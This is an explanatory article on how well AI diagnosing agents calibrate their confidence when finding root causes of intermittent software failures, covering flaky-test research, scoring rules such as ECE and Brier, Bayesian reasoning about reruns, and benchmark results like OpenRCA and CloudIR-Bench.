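# Calibration of AI agents when diagnosing root causes of intermittent system failures

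## What is an intermittent failure, and what is a calibrated diagnosis?

An intermittent failure is a malfunction of a computer system that occurs on some occasions and not on others, under conditions that look the same to the observer. For example, a web service may answer all but a handful of the day's requests correctly, or an automated test may both pass and fail on the same version of the code, which programmers call a flaky test. Root cause analysis (RCA) is the search for the defect behind such a failure. Software companies now give part of that work to diagnosing agents, which are language models that choose their own queries and tools in a loop and then report a cause, often with a numerical confidence. An agent is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct, so that about 70% of the causes it reports with 70% confidence turn out to be right.

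### A service that times out a few times a day

Suppose an online shop runs an order service, and a few checkout requests time out each day. The code that cancels an order borrows a database connection and, in one rare branch, never returns it. The service can hold at most fifty connections. A clean-up job recovers the lost ones every hour, so enough usually remain. When a burst of orders arrives while many are missing, requests time out waiting for a free connection.

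Reliability engineers have a separate word for each link in this chain, usually defined as in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. The missing line of code is the fault. The shrunken supply of connections is the error, a wrong internal state that may never lead to anything a user notices. The timed-out checkout is the failure. The burst of orders is the trigger, the event or condition that makes an existing fault cause a failure on a given occasion. Without the burst, that afternoon's orders would have gone through, but the timeouts would have come back another day. Engineers would call the leak the root cause because repairing the cancellation code would end the timeouts.

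An agent investigating the timeouts can't see the leak at first. It works from telemetry, meaning the metrics, logs and request traces that the system records as it runs. It queries the error rate and finds that the timeouts began on Tuesday. It suspects a bad release and checks the deployment history, which lists a new version on Tuesday morning. It searches the logs for contrary evidence and finds none. Then it reports with 90% confidence that Tuesday's deployment slowed the checkout code. But the shop also began a sale that Tuesday, which brought the bursts of orders.

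Microsoft Azure's *Root Cause Analysis*, the documentation for a commercial diagnosing agent, describes the same cycle of gathering context, forming hypotheses, testing each one and explaining the conclusion. In its worked example, an ordering service returns errors, and the first hypothesis is again a recent deployment. The agent rejects it because the last deployment was three days old and the error rate had been stable until thirty minutes earlier. It then finds an overloaded database with a missing index. That check works because the errors began at a clear time. It is harder to apply to timeouts that occur a few times a day, since they have no clear start and a quiet stretch before or after a release may be luck.

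Some diagnostic agents already report their confidence. Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* shows an assistant that attaches a confidence score to each theory it tests. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues at Google, describes agents that must log the hypotheses they considered and their confidence level. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping production services running.) If Google's agent, AI Operator, cannot identify a cause, it passes the incident to a human along with its investigation history. This is a form of abstention, which means reporting that the evidence is insufficient to identify the cause instead of naming one.

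People have trouble with intermittent evidence too. On 18 November 2025 Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for many websites, had its worst outage since 2019. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) explains that a database query rebuilt a configuration file every five minutes. Engineers were partway through changing permissions on the database cluster, and the file came out good or bad depending on which part of the cluster ran the query. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again. *Cloudflare outage analysis* (ThousandEyes, 2025) describes how, from outside the network, the same test might succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed at 11:45. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack, partly because their status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time. Later every part of the cluster produced the bad file,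 and the failure became steady. The trigger was a recent change, so an agent that always suspects the latest change will sometimes be right.

### Where intermittency comes from

Most counts of what causes intermittent failures come from flaky tests, because programmers can rerun a test at will and the fix leaves a record in the code's history. The mix of causes in production systems may well be different.

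Timing is the most common cause in many of these counts. Two threads may touch the same data, so that the result depends on which one the operating system runs first. Or a test may start a background operation and check the result before the operation has finished, a mistake known as an asynchronous wait. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) summarises a taxonomy by Luo and colleagues, who read 201 commits that dealt with flakiness in 51 open-source Java projects. They sorted the causes into ten categories, of which asynchronous waits, concurrency and test order were the most common. *A Preliminary Study of Fixed Flaky Tests in Rust Projects on GitHub* (2025) found a similar pattern in a smaller sample of 53 repaired tests, with asynchronous waits accounting for 33.9% and concurrency for 24.5%.

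Shared state is the second large source. One test leaves a file or a changed setting behind, and another passes or fails depending on whether it runs before or after the first. In JavaScript, according to *A Systematic Evaluation of Environmental Flakiness in JavaScript Tests* (2026), the leftovers are either shared files or shared "mocks", the stand-ins that tests use for real components. Order dependence caused 59% of the 7,571 flaky tests in a large survey of Python projects that *Evaluating Shaker* cites, and concurrency caused far fewer. *Detecting and Evaluating Order-Dependent Flaky Tests in JavaScript* (2025) cites another study that found 50.5%. These figures may differ from the Java ones partly because Luo and colleagues counted what developers had chosen to work on, while the Python survey started from 876,186 test cases, whether or not anyone had repaired them. *Flaky Tests in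 a Large Industrial Database Management System* (2026) also cites evidence that causes vary with the part of the system under test, the application domain and the programming language. An agent that expects the same causes in a new codebase as in a previous one may therefore start by investigating the wrong cause.

Load and resource limits cause failures that vary with traffic. The shop's connection pool is one example. Others are tests that fail whenever the machine is slow because their time limit is too short, and tests that break when the disk fills up. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026) includes both among its categories. Overload can also outlast its trigger. In *SREGym*, a test environment where agents diagnose faults in running cloud software, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) set up a hotel-booking application with a 50-millisecond connection timeout and up to 30 retries,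 then sent it 3,000 requests per second. A brief shortage of processor time made the requests time out and retry together, and the retries kept the system overloaded after the shortage had passed. Engineers call this a metastable failure. An investigator who arrives late sees the overload but not the event that started it.

Networks and hardware are the other main sources of intermittent failures. Network-related cases made up 9.4% of the total in the Rust study and included lost connections, certificate problems and a port already in use. In the Python survey, 28% of flaky tests were traced to infrastructure. Failing hardware can be harder to recognise from software. Avižienis and colleagues mention memory chips that fail only on certain data patterns, and components whose behaviour changes with temperature. In one SREGym problem, disk reads fail intermittently on a single machine. The application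 on that machine logs the failed reads, so an agent first sees evidence about the application, although the fault is two layers below it.

### Bugs that vanish on a second try

*Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) borrowed names from physics to distinguish repeatable bugs from elusive ones. A "Bohrbug" is solid, like Bohr's model of the atom. The same operation fails every time, so ordinary testing finds it. A "Heisenbug" goes away when someone looks for it, because observing it disturbs the conditions it needs. Gray conjectured that most faults in mature production software are elusive, because reviews, testing and months of use will have removed the bugs that fail every time. The remaining bugs depend on rare circumstances such as a race between processes, a full disk or a passing hardware fault. After a restart, the same operation will probably work because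 the conditions are slightly different.

Gray supported this with one experiment. Tandem's print spooler ran as a pair of processes, and if one stopped on detecting a fault, its twin retried the work. A fault that also stopped the twin counted as a Bohrbug. In the error logs of several dozen systems, 1 software fault in 132 was a Bohrbug, though this figure comes from a single well-tested program. Gray also cited a study of IBM's MVS operating system, where recovery routines kept the system running in 76% of cases. In *Understanding Bohr-Mandel bugs through ODC Triggers*, Chillarege (2011) estimated that roughly 20 to 40% of bugs found in the field are elusive. The estimates may differ partly because of what each study counted, since one elusive defect can leave many entries in an error log.

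The "Mandelbug" in Chillarege's title, named after the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, is a later and broader term for any fault whose route to failure is complex enough that the failure looks random. A long delay may separate the fault's activation from the visible failure, so that repeating the last few steps doesn't reproduce it. Or the outcome may depend on the program's surroundings, such as the operating system's scheduling, other programs or the hardware. In this scheme, Heisenbugs are Mandelbugs that change their behaviour when probed. Ageing-related bugs are Mandelbugs that let small errors build up, such as memory that a program never releases, so failures become more frequent the longer the program runs, until a restart clears them. Chillarege objects that the definitions cause confusion about what the terms mean by leaving out triggers.

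The objection matters for diagnosis because whether a failure looks random depends on which conditions the observer can see. The shop's timeouts look random to someone watching only response times, but they are almost predictable to someone who also plots the number of free connections. A well-chosen query can therefore turn an intermittent failure into a repeatable one, and an agent that never makes the query has to reason from what else happened at about the same time. Restarting the service often restores it, but also wipes out the leaked connections that would have shown what was wrong.

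### Calibration, discrimination and two ways to score them

*PACE-LM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to attach calibrated confidence to root causes proposed by language models. The paper reports that the proposed causes usually look correct and that engineers could not tell at first sight which ones were. A trustworthy confidence score would help engineers decide which diagnoses to follow. Testing whether the scores are trustworthy takes a record of many diagnoses, because one in ten diagnoses made at 90% confidence should be wrong, so a single error is little evidence either way.

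If an agent states 90% confidence in each of 100 diagnoses and 60 are right, its confidence exceeds its success rate by 30 percentage points. Chance does not explain this gap, because the margin of error for a 60% success rate over 100 cases is about ten percentage points either way.

When confidence varies from one diagnosis to the next, the usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst groups diagnoses of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

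ECE = Σ (nₖ / n) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of diagnoses in group k, and n is the total number. The example has a single group, so the ECE is 0.30. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) warns that the result can shift with the number and width of the groups.

The Brier score, which can be computed without grouping the diagnoses, is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower scores are better. Each of the 60 correct diagnoses contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the 40 incorrect ones contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the score is 0.33. If the agent had said 60% every time, the contributions would have been 0.16 and 0.36, and the score would have been 0.24.

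An agent that always says 60% is perfectly calibrated on this record, but an engineer can't use its confidence to decide which diagnoses to trust, because every diagnosis gets the same number. The agent shows no discrimination, which is the degree to which confidence separates correct diagnoses from incorrect ones. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked correct diagnosis has higher confidence than a randomly picked incorrect one, with ties counting half. A constant forecast scores 0.50, the same as guessing.

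Now suppose the agent can separate its more reliable diagnoses from its less reliable ones. It gives 50 of the same 100 diagnoses high confidence, and 45 of those are right. It gives the other 50 lower confidence, and 15 of those are right. The table compares four ways of assigning confidence to these 100 diagnoses, 60 of which are right.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
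| Always 90% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Always 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 90% for the better half, 30% for the rest | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 95% for the better half, 85% for the rest | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.81 |

The first and last rows have the same ECE and average confidence but need different treatment. Someone with a record of past outcomes can turn the last row into the third by relabelling 95% as 90% and 85% as 30%. Relabelling the first row can only produce the second, because its confidence levels don't separate the diagnoses more likely to be right from those less likely to be.

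The Brier score reflects both properties. Lin and colleagues cite Murphy's 1973 decomposition, which splits the score into a penalty for miscalibration, a reward for separating easy cases from hard ones, and a remainder set by the overall success rate. For the agent that always reports 90% confidence, the penalty is 0.30² = 0.09, the reward is zero and the remainder is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, for a score of 0.33. In the third row, the penalty is zero and the reward is 0.09, so the score falls to 0.15. Brier scores are hard to compare between studies because the remainder changes with the agent's success rate.

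### What has to be settled before a diagnosis counts as correct

All of these scores require judging each diagnosis right or wrong, and some people who study accidents deny that this judgement makes sense. Cook's *How Complex Systems Fail*, a short treatise by a physician, calls attribution to a root cause "fundamentally wrong". Cook argues that complex systems have layers of defence that stop most single failures, so an accident requires several small failures to coincide, each necessary but not sufficient alone. In Cook's view, singling out one as the root satisfies a social need to blame something specific, and knowing the outcome makes the warning signs look plainer than they were at the time. Kitchen Soap's *Each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012) applies the argument to web service outages.

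The shop example supports Cook's view, because the leak, the burst of orders, the limit of fifty connections and the hourly clean-up all had to coincide. If any one of them had been different, the checkout might have gone through. The usual definition of a cause doesn't single one out either. *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*, a text on debugging, defines a cause as an earlier event without which the later one would not have occurred, and both the leak and the burst of orders meet that definition. Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, so calling something a fault involves some judgement. They add that system failures often come from several faults present at once.

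Cook's argument does defeat the idea that every failure has a single root waiting to be found. Scoring can manage with less. It needs an agreement, made before the agent reports, on what an answer must contain, and the agreement can list several contributing faults if several mattered. Three points need settling:

- **Component.** Which part of the system did the trouble start in, as opposed to the parts that suffered from it? For the shop this is the order-cancellation code. An answer that names the database has picked a victim.
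- **Mechanism.** What exactly went wrong there? "A problem with connections" could describe a dozen faults. "Cancelled orders never return their connection" tells an engineer what to repair.
- **Scope.** Which symptoms belong to this failure? At Cloudflare the status page did not, and counting it in made an attack look likelier than it was.

SREGym scores diagnoses along these lines, using a language model to compare the agent's answer with the known fault. The model answers nine yes-or-no questions in three equally weighted groups, which cover the originating component, the details of the fault and the extent of the impact. The pass mark is 7/9, so an answer that misses a whole group fails because it can score at most 6/9. Clark and colleagues checked the method on 100 diagnoses, and its verdict matched a human expert's in 95% of them.

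Cook's point about hindsight still holds despite this reply. In SREGym, the experimenters planted the fault, so they know the cause. For a real outage, the reference answer is a report that engineers wrote afterwards, and it reflects where they chose to stop investigating. An agent that disagrees with such a report is usually wrong, but occasionally the report is wrong instead.

The calibration figures also depend on how strictly agreement is defined. Suppose the 60 correct diagnoses in the invented record all named the right component, but only 40 also had the right mechanism and scope. If a diagnosis must get all three right to count as correct, the gap between confidence and success grows from 0.30 to 0.50, although the agent's reports are the same.

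## How much can a run of passes or failures tell about the cause?

Whether 90% confidence in a diagnosis is too high depends on how much confidence the evidence can support. For an intermittent failure, much of that evidence is a record of passes and failures. The shop's checkout timed out now and then, an engineer changed something, and the next twenty test orders went through. Those twenty passes support the fix, and so the engineer's suspected cause, less strongly than they appear to, and basic probability shows by how much.

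### How long a failure can stay hidden

If each run fails with probability p, regardless of how the other runs turn out, the chance that n runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 5%, twenty runs would all pass about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), even if an engineer had changed nothing.

To find how many clean runs would be surprising if nothing had changed, set (1 − p)ⁿ to 5% or less and solve for n:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

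If a failure occurs in a fraction p of runs, it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once when p = 5%. The number rises to 299 at p = 1% and 2,995 at p = 0.1%, so 3/p is a good approximation. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) uses the same reasoning to estimate how many reruns will expose a flaky test with 95% probability. Twenty clean runs in a row have less than a 5% chance of happening only if the failure rate is above about 14%.

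These figures assume a known p, but p is usually an estimate from a handful of failures. One failure in twenty runs gives an observed rate of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 25%. Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues (2025) found in *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* that this problem remains for rare failures even with very large samples. They ran the tests of Qiskit Terra, a library for programming quantum computers, 10,000 times on each of 23 releases. A test that failed once in 10,000 runs had an observed rate of 0.01%, but its true rate could plausibly have been as low as 0.0018%. At that lower rate, a 95% chance of seeing the test fail again would require about 169,000 runs.

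### From a clean run to belief in a fix

The 36% above is the chance of twenty clean runs if the fix did nothing. What the engineer wants is the chance that the fix worked, given the twenty clean runs, and that also depends on how plausible the fix was beforehand. Suppose the engineer gave it a 50% chance. If it worked, twenty passes were certain. Bayes' rule then gives

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.36) ≈ 0.74

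So the clean runs raise the probability that the fix worked from 50% to 74%. An agent that reports "it passed 20 times, so it is fixed" is claiming near-certainty when there is still about a one in four chance that the fix did nothing. The table shows how the probability that the fix worked changes with the failure rate before the fix, the number of clean runs and the initial belief.

| Failure rate before the fix | Clean runs | Belief if it began at 20% | Belief if it began at 50% |
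|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 41% | 74% |
| 5% | 59 | 84% | 95% |
| 1% | 20 | 23% | 55% |
| 1% | 299 | 83% | 95% |

An agent that guesses at fixes should start nearer the 20% column, and human fixes are sometimes guesses too. Lam, Muşlu and colleagues (2020) studied repairs to flaky tests at Microsoft, where the most common repair for tests with asynchronous waits was to lengthen the wait. They picked five of these repairs at random and shortened the waits again. Four of the five tests still passed 100 times out of 100 at every setting tried. Developers had raised one test's wait from 600 to 1,000, yet it passed every time with a wait of 100. The researchers concluded that the longer waits were probably educated guesses unrelated to the failures, and that nobody had found the root cause. Even 100 straight passes leave open a failure rate of up to about 3%, so the short waits could still cause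 occasional failures. But if a test passes 100 times with the short wait, passing with the long one is weak evidence that the wait was the problem.

The calculation also assumed that a fix either works completely or does nothing, but many changes work partially. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the change removed the fault, a 25% chance that it cut the failure rate from 5% to 1%, and a 25% chance that it did nothing. After twenty clean runs, those probabilities become 63%, 26% and 11%. The runs make a useless change much less likely but barely change the probability of a partial fix. A partial fix can leave the root cause in place. A larger connection pool at the shop, for example, would make the trigger rarer without fixing the leak.

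A single new failure is much stronger evidence than another pass because it shows that the problem isn't completely gone. The diagnosis may still have been right, though. If two faults both cause checkout timeouts, repairing one won't stop the timeouts caused by the other.

### When failures come in clusters

The weakest assumption in these calculations is often that runs are independent. Suppose a fault causes failures only on the one day in ten when a backup job runs, and half the runs on that day fail. The overall failure rate is still 5%, but twenty runs on a single afternoon will all pass about 90% of the time, because the afternoon probably isn't on a backup day. Twenty passes therefore raise confidence in the fix from 50% to only 53%. If the engineer had spread the twenty runs over twenty days, and the backup days fell at random, confidence would be 74% again. Kim and colleagues point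 out that clustering can produce longer failure-free stretches than the independent model predicts, so rerun counts based on that model are too optimistic.

Real tests can be more extreme. Lam, Winter and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Reproducibility and Characteristics of Flaky Tests Through Test Reruns*, ran the test suites of 26 Java modules 4,000 times each. Some tests in one module failed only if they started between about 58 minutes 20 seconds and 59 minutes 55 seconds past the hour. Over a whole hour that is a failure rate of 2.64%, for which the formula gives about 112 clean runs. But if someone did all 112 at a quarter past, every run would pass even if the fault were still there.

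In another module, three tests claimed network ports from a pool of 152 by creating marker files that nothing deleted. All three tests passed fifty times in a row, one failed on the 51st run, and from the 52nd run all three failed every time until the researchers moved to a fresh virtual machine. The overall failure rate was about 50%. If the runs had been independent, fifty straight passes at that rate would happen less than once in 10¹⁵ attempts. An investigator who saw only the pass/fail record would probably look for whatever changed at run 51, although only the number of leftover files had changed. Moving to a fresh machine would also have seemed to fix the problem for the next fifty runs.

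Failures cluster across tests as well as over time. In *Systemic Flakiness*, Parry, Hilton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 10,000 runs of the test suites of 24 Java projects and found that 75% of the flaky tests belonged to groups, averaging 13.5 tests, that tended to fail in the same runs. In one pair, both tests failed in exactly the same 8 runs out of 10,000, each time because a server refused the connection. Most of the groups traced back to network trouble or unstable external services. Thirteen tests failing together are therefore often one event, and an agent that counts them as thirteen separate confirmations of its theory will be far too confident. The joint failure is still useful evidence, because it points to something the tests share.

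Missing a cause that many failures share can lead to blaming the wrong thing. *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (Berndt, Nochta and Bach, 2023) describes "global issues" in the testing of a large database system, which are problems that did not come from the test code. In July 2021 these issues affected roughly 10% of builds and caused many tests to be labelled as flaky. To study the tests themselves, the researchers had to discard builds in which 1% or more of the tests failed.

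### How many reruns it takes in practice

The largest rerun experiments show how rare some failures are. Alshammari, Morris and colleagues, in *FlakeFlagger*, ran the full test suites of 24 Java projects 10,000 times each, using more than five years of computing time. (Parry and colleagues later reanalysed these runs.) They found 811 flaky tests, about 3.6% of the total. Then they estimated how many of the 811 a smaller number of reruns would have exposed:

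- 10 reruns would have found 26%.
- 100 reruns would have found 45%.
- 1,000 reruns would have found 67%.

The estimates treat failures as independent and vary widely between projects. Ten reruns would have exposed 71% of the flaky tests in Spring Boot, a framework for building web services, while 1,000 would have exposed only 4% of those in the application server WildFly. More than a third of the 811 tests failed in ten or fewer of the 10,000 runs.

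Even 10,000 reruns missed some flaky tests. Earlier researchers had reported 70 flaky tests, not counting those that depend on running order, in the same versions of some of these projects. Alshammari and colleagues saw only 28 of them fail intermittently. They checked the earlier logs by hand and confirmed that the rest were flaky too. They also reproduced only 10 of 20 flaky tests from another study, whose logs no longer existed. The earlier researchers had used different machines and settings, so some of the missed tests may fail only under conditions that the 10,000 runs never produced, and more reruns under the same conditions wouldn't reveal them.

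Kim and colleagues found similarly low rates in Qiskit Terra, where half of the 62 flaky tests failed less than about once in 1,000 runs. If a test fails once in 10,000 runs, 1,000 reruns have less than a 10% chance of catching it. The failures also seemed to be cured in one release. Version 0.45.1 had 21 flaky tests, version 0.45.2 had none in 10,000 runs, and version 0.45.3 had 18. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because even a single test with the typical failure rate would have only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing 10,000 independent runs. Something about that release, or the conditions during its runs, probably suppressed the failures temporarily. Someone who stopped testing at 0.45.2 could have cited those 10,000 clean runs in support of any explanation.

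Most teams rerun far less than this, often just to see whether a failed test can also pass. Berndt and colleagues report that the testing system at SAP HANA reruns a failed test three times and accepts it if any run passes. A few reruns are usually enough to recognise a rare failure as intermittent, since a test that fails 1% of the time will pass its first rerun 99% of the time if the runs are independent. In the Java study, Lam and colleagues found that five reruns after a failure were enough in at least 82% of cases. The exceptions are failures that come in bursts. Of 35,634 builds with intermittent outcomes in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026), 10,406 needed more than one rerun before the outcome changed, and a few needed as many as 20. During a burst, the failure looks repeatable, and an investigator may start looking for a fault that causes a failure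 every time.

One rerun can often show that a failure is intermittent, but it may take hundreds or thousands to show that it has gone. An agent that has just seen three reruns pass has shown only that the failure is intermittent. Even finding no failures at all may be weak evidence that the system is sound. *Do Test and Environmental Complexity Increase Flakiness?* (2024) cites an earlier SAP HANA study in which most system tests turned out to be somewhat flaky as they were repeated more times. It therefore measures how often each test fails instead of sorting tests into flaky and reliable.

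### Acting after a bad spell

A wrong diagnosis can also seem right because of when someone acts on it. Suppose the shop's timeouts vary randomly, following a Poisson distribution with an average of five a day. About one day a month will have ten or more. Suppose also that the engineer restarts the service on those days, and that the restart has no lasting effect. The next day will have fewer than ten timeouts 97% of the time, and five on average, so the restart will seem to have cut the timeouts by half or more.

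This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by one closer to the average. Morton and Torgerson (2005), in *Regression to the mean*, warn medical researchers that people can mistake this change for the effect of a treatment. Another paper called *Regression to the mean* (2005) notes that the regression is more noticeable when researchers follow up only cases selected by their first measurement. An alert that calls in an agent when errors pass a threshold selects cases in this way.

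The drop in timeouts is only weak evidence that the restart worked. Having fewer than ten timeouts the next day was certain if the restart worked and 97% likely if it did nothing, so by Bayes' rule, a 50% belief that it worked should rise to about 51%. A better test is to compare the drop with what happened after earlier bad days when nobody did anything. If timeouts fell just as quickly then, the drop is no evidence that the restart helped.

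### One recent change among many

An agent that finds a deployment shortly before the first failure has some evidence that the deployment caused the failures. The more often the two would coincide by chance, the weaker that evidence is. The likelihood ratio measures its strength. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the deployment is the cause, divided by its probability if something else is. Multiplying the prior odds that the deployment is the cause by this ratio gives the new odds.

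Suppose that, in the agent's experience, a recent change causes 30% of failures like this one, which is odds of 3 to 7. When a change is the cause, the first failure follows within an hour 80% of the time. If the company makes one change a day, a failure with some other cause has a 1 in 24 chance, or about 4%, of starting in the hour after the change. When a failure does start in that hour, the likelihood ratio is about 19, and the probability that the change caused it rises from 30% to 89%.

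If a company instead makes twelve changes a day, two hours apart, there is a 50% chance at any moment that somebody changed something in the past hour. The ratio falls to 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and the probability rises only to 41%, even though both companies saw a deployment followed by a failure less than an hour later.

The coincidence is even weaker evidence when failures are intermittent, because the first failure anyone sees may come long after the fault arrived. If the timeouts are so infrequent that the agent can date their beginning only to within a day, the window at the second company will always contain a dozen changes. The coincidence was certain whatever the cause, so the ratio is 1 and the agent has learned nothing from it. The shop's new release and its sale both began on the Tuesday when the timeouts appeared, so the date alone can't show which of them is the more likely cause.

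### Debugging that hides the fault

Gray's Heisenbugs disappear when someone looks for them, and the Java study by Lam and colleagues shows that a small change in timing can be enough to hide or expose a failure. In two of the tests they inspected, one thread removes an item from a shared collection while another checks that the collection is empty. If the check comes first, the test fails. Both tests contained a two-second pause that developers had disabled, in one case with a note about speeding up the tests. The researchers could make each test fail reliably by adding a delay at the right point. Deleting a 20-millisecond pause made a third test fail reliably.

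Writing a log message takes time, so adding one can change the order in which threads run. If an agent adds logging and a candidate fix in the same build and the failure stops, the fix may have worked or the logging may have hidden the fault, and the results fit both explanations equally well. Removing the logging while keeping the fix would help distinguish them, if the agent then runs the test enough times.

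Running the suspect code alone can also change the failure rate. One test in the study starts a server and fails if startup takes too long. It failed 39.1% of the time when run alone but 10.9% of the time as part of its suite, because earlier tests had already caused Java to compile the code into a faster form. The failure rate in the suite ranged from 0% to 20.1%, depending on the order of the tests.

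Failure rates from before and after a patch are comparable only if the test conditions stay the same. Suppose an agent measures the 39.1% rate by running this test alone, applies a useless patch, and then runs the whole suite twenty times without a failure. At the 39.1% rate, the chance of twenty passes would be about 1 in 20,000, which looks like proof that the patch worked. At the suite's average rate, the chance is about 10%, and in some test orders the test always passes. Kim and colleagues had a similar problem. Qiskit's developers told them that their study ran more tests in parallel than was normal for the project. When the researchers reduced the number, fewer tests were flaky.

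### Several causes that predict the same record

When two causes make the same record of passes and failures equally likely, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, so the record doesn't change their relative odds. *On the Diagnosis of Flaky Job Failures* (2025) gives an example from the telecommunications company TELUS. An automated build job may seem to fail because it could not look up a network address, when the real problem is in the underlying infrastructure. Developers have to choose which team to ask, and a request can wait up to 48 hours before anyone picks it up.

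Suppose 60% of past cases with this log message were network faults and 40% were infrastructure faults. If nothing else in the record separates the two, a calibrated agent should report those same probabilities. An agent that names the network with 90% confidence will be right in only 60% of such cases, like the overconfident agent in the earlier table. Rereading the message or finding ten more copies of it doesn't help if both causes would have produced them.

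The agent can still be confident about what the two causes have in common. Here it could say with near-certainty that the fault lies outside the code under test, which may be enough to stop a developer from rewriting a test that works. Similarly, Parry and colleagues used source code, error messages and stack traces, which list the functions a program was running when it failed, to assign a broad cause to 43 of their 45 groups of flaky tests. But they could not suggest a repair for 14 of them, partly because they didn't know the projects well.

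To become more confident in one cause, the agent needs evidence that the rival causes would not also produce. The existing record often lacks such evidence. In *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?*, Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues (2026) could identify a cause from the test code and log for only 42% of the 86 flaky tests they examined. For the others, an agent would have to gather more data by running the software, ideally in an experiment that would turn out differently depending on the cause. Until then, its confidence in any one cause should stay low, however well that cause fits the record.

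## How often do agents find the cause of production failures, and what changes when the fault comes and goes?

In public tests, few agents diagnose production failures correctly 90% of the time, so 90% confidence in a diagnosis would usually be too high. Most of these tests use faults that stay in place until someone removes them, and in many the agent works from a recording of a past failure. The clearest test of an intermittent fault uses a disk on which some reads fail, and none of the three agents that tried it passed.

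### Diagnosing from recorded telemetry

OpenRCA, a benchmark published in 2025, contains 335 recorded failures from three enterprise systems (Bank, Telecom and Market). For each failure, the agent receives half an hour of telemetry and must report one or more of the start time, the component that caused the failure and the reason, choosing the last two from fixed lists. An answer scores only if every requested part is right, and a start time must be within a minute of the recorded one.

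The best agent in the original study wrote and ran its own code to search the data, but solved only 11.3% of cases, according to Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) in *EviRCA*. Part of the difficulty is the volume of data. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, measured a single half-hour at roughly 2 GB, far more than a model can read at once. They also found that the OpenRCA agent often left some files unopened.

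In 2026 several methods solved about 40% of cases. Wang and colleagues used an ordinary program to search for anomalies. The program compares every metric with that component's normal behaviour over the day, looks for failed or slow requests and telltale bursts of log messages, and writes a short card for each anomaly. The model reads the cards, can request more detail, and chooses among the candidates. This approach solved 40.6% and 43.9% of cases with two models, while earlier methods using the same models solved at most 15.2%. In the unsolved cases, they found that the main difficulty was judging evidence the model already had.

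Knowledge of the particular system also makes a large difference. Gopal and Krishnan cite results for RCAFlow, a method that used the model DeepSeek-V3 and a knowledge base of fault-handling rules. Its published percentages imply that it succeeded in 130 of the 335 cases with the knowledge base and 40 without it. In their own experiment, on GPT-5.2, Gopal and Krishnan gave a model failures from one deployment of Market, along with the right answers, and had it write rules for recognising each type of fault. On 78 failures from a second deployment, using these rules raised the success rate from 14.1% to 35.9%. When a model wrote rules from only the fault types and metric names, the rate was 19.2%, so most of the gain seems to have come from the worked examples.

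Both methods fit intermittent failures poorly. Such rules come from past failures with known causes, and a rare failure supplies few of those. The evidence cards also deliberately leave out short disturbances. The program reports a metric only if it stays abnormal for several samples in a row. OpenRCA's metrics arrive about once a minute, so a ten-second burst of timeouts might never appear on a card, although the separate checks on requests and logs could still catch it.

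Some correct answers may also be lucky guesses. *DataTrace* (2026) reports that OpenRCA 2.0, a successor that also examines the agent's reasoning, found many correct identifications to be "ungrounded", meaning the agent's evidence did not support them. An agent that guesses well on one set of faults may not guess well on another, so its success rate on a benchmark is an unreliable guide to how confident it should be elsewhere.

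### Diagnosing from an incident report

Engineers often start without telemetry, perhaps with only a paragraph about what customers noticed. Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) built *CloudIR-Bench* from 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed the sentences that revealed the cause, had GPT-4.1 condense the rest, and asked eight models what had gone wrong. The models had no tools, so the benchmark tests their first guess more than their ability to investigate.

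Tran and colleagues scored most of the answers by their similarity to the engineers' account of the cause. On one measure, BERTScore, which compares the meanings of the words in two texts, GPT-4.1 scored between about 80 and 82 out of 100 on each provider's incidents, and the weakest of the eight models scored between 77 and 79. But when the researchers read 375 predictions from three models by hand, only 26.4% were right. Out of 125 predictions each, GPT-4.1 got 34 right, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 got 33 and Qwen3-32B got 32. All three are well behind the models of late 2026, and the researchers checked no newer model's answers by hand.

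The similarity scores are misleading because many accounts of causes have the form "A due to B", where A is what customers saw and B is the cause. The summary usually mentions A, so a model's answer can repeat A, get B wrong and still share most of its words with the right answer. In a July 2022 incident, Google's customers could not attach files to support requests. The recorded cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers. The model's answer was that file uploads had failed, probably because of a "backend service, API, or database". This answer still scored well because both texts mention users and file uploads.

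Google's account of the cause describes those upload failures as intermittent. But the summary given to the model described a fault that affected 100% of users for five and a half hours, with no indication that some uploads might have worked.

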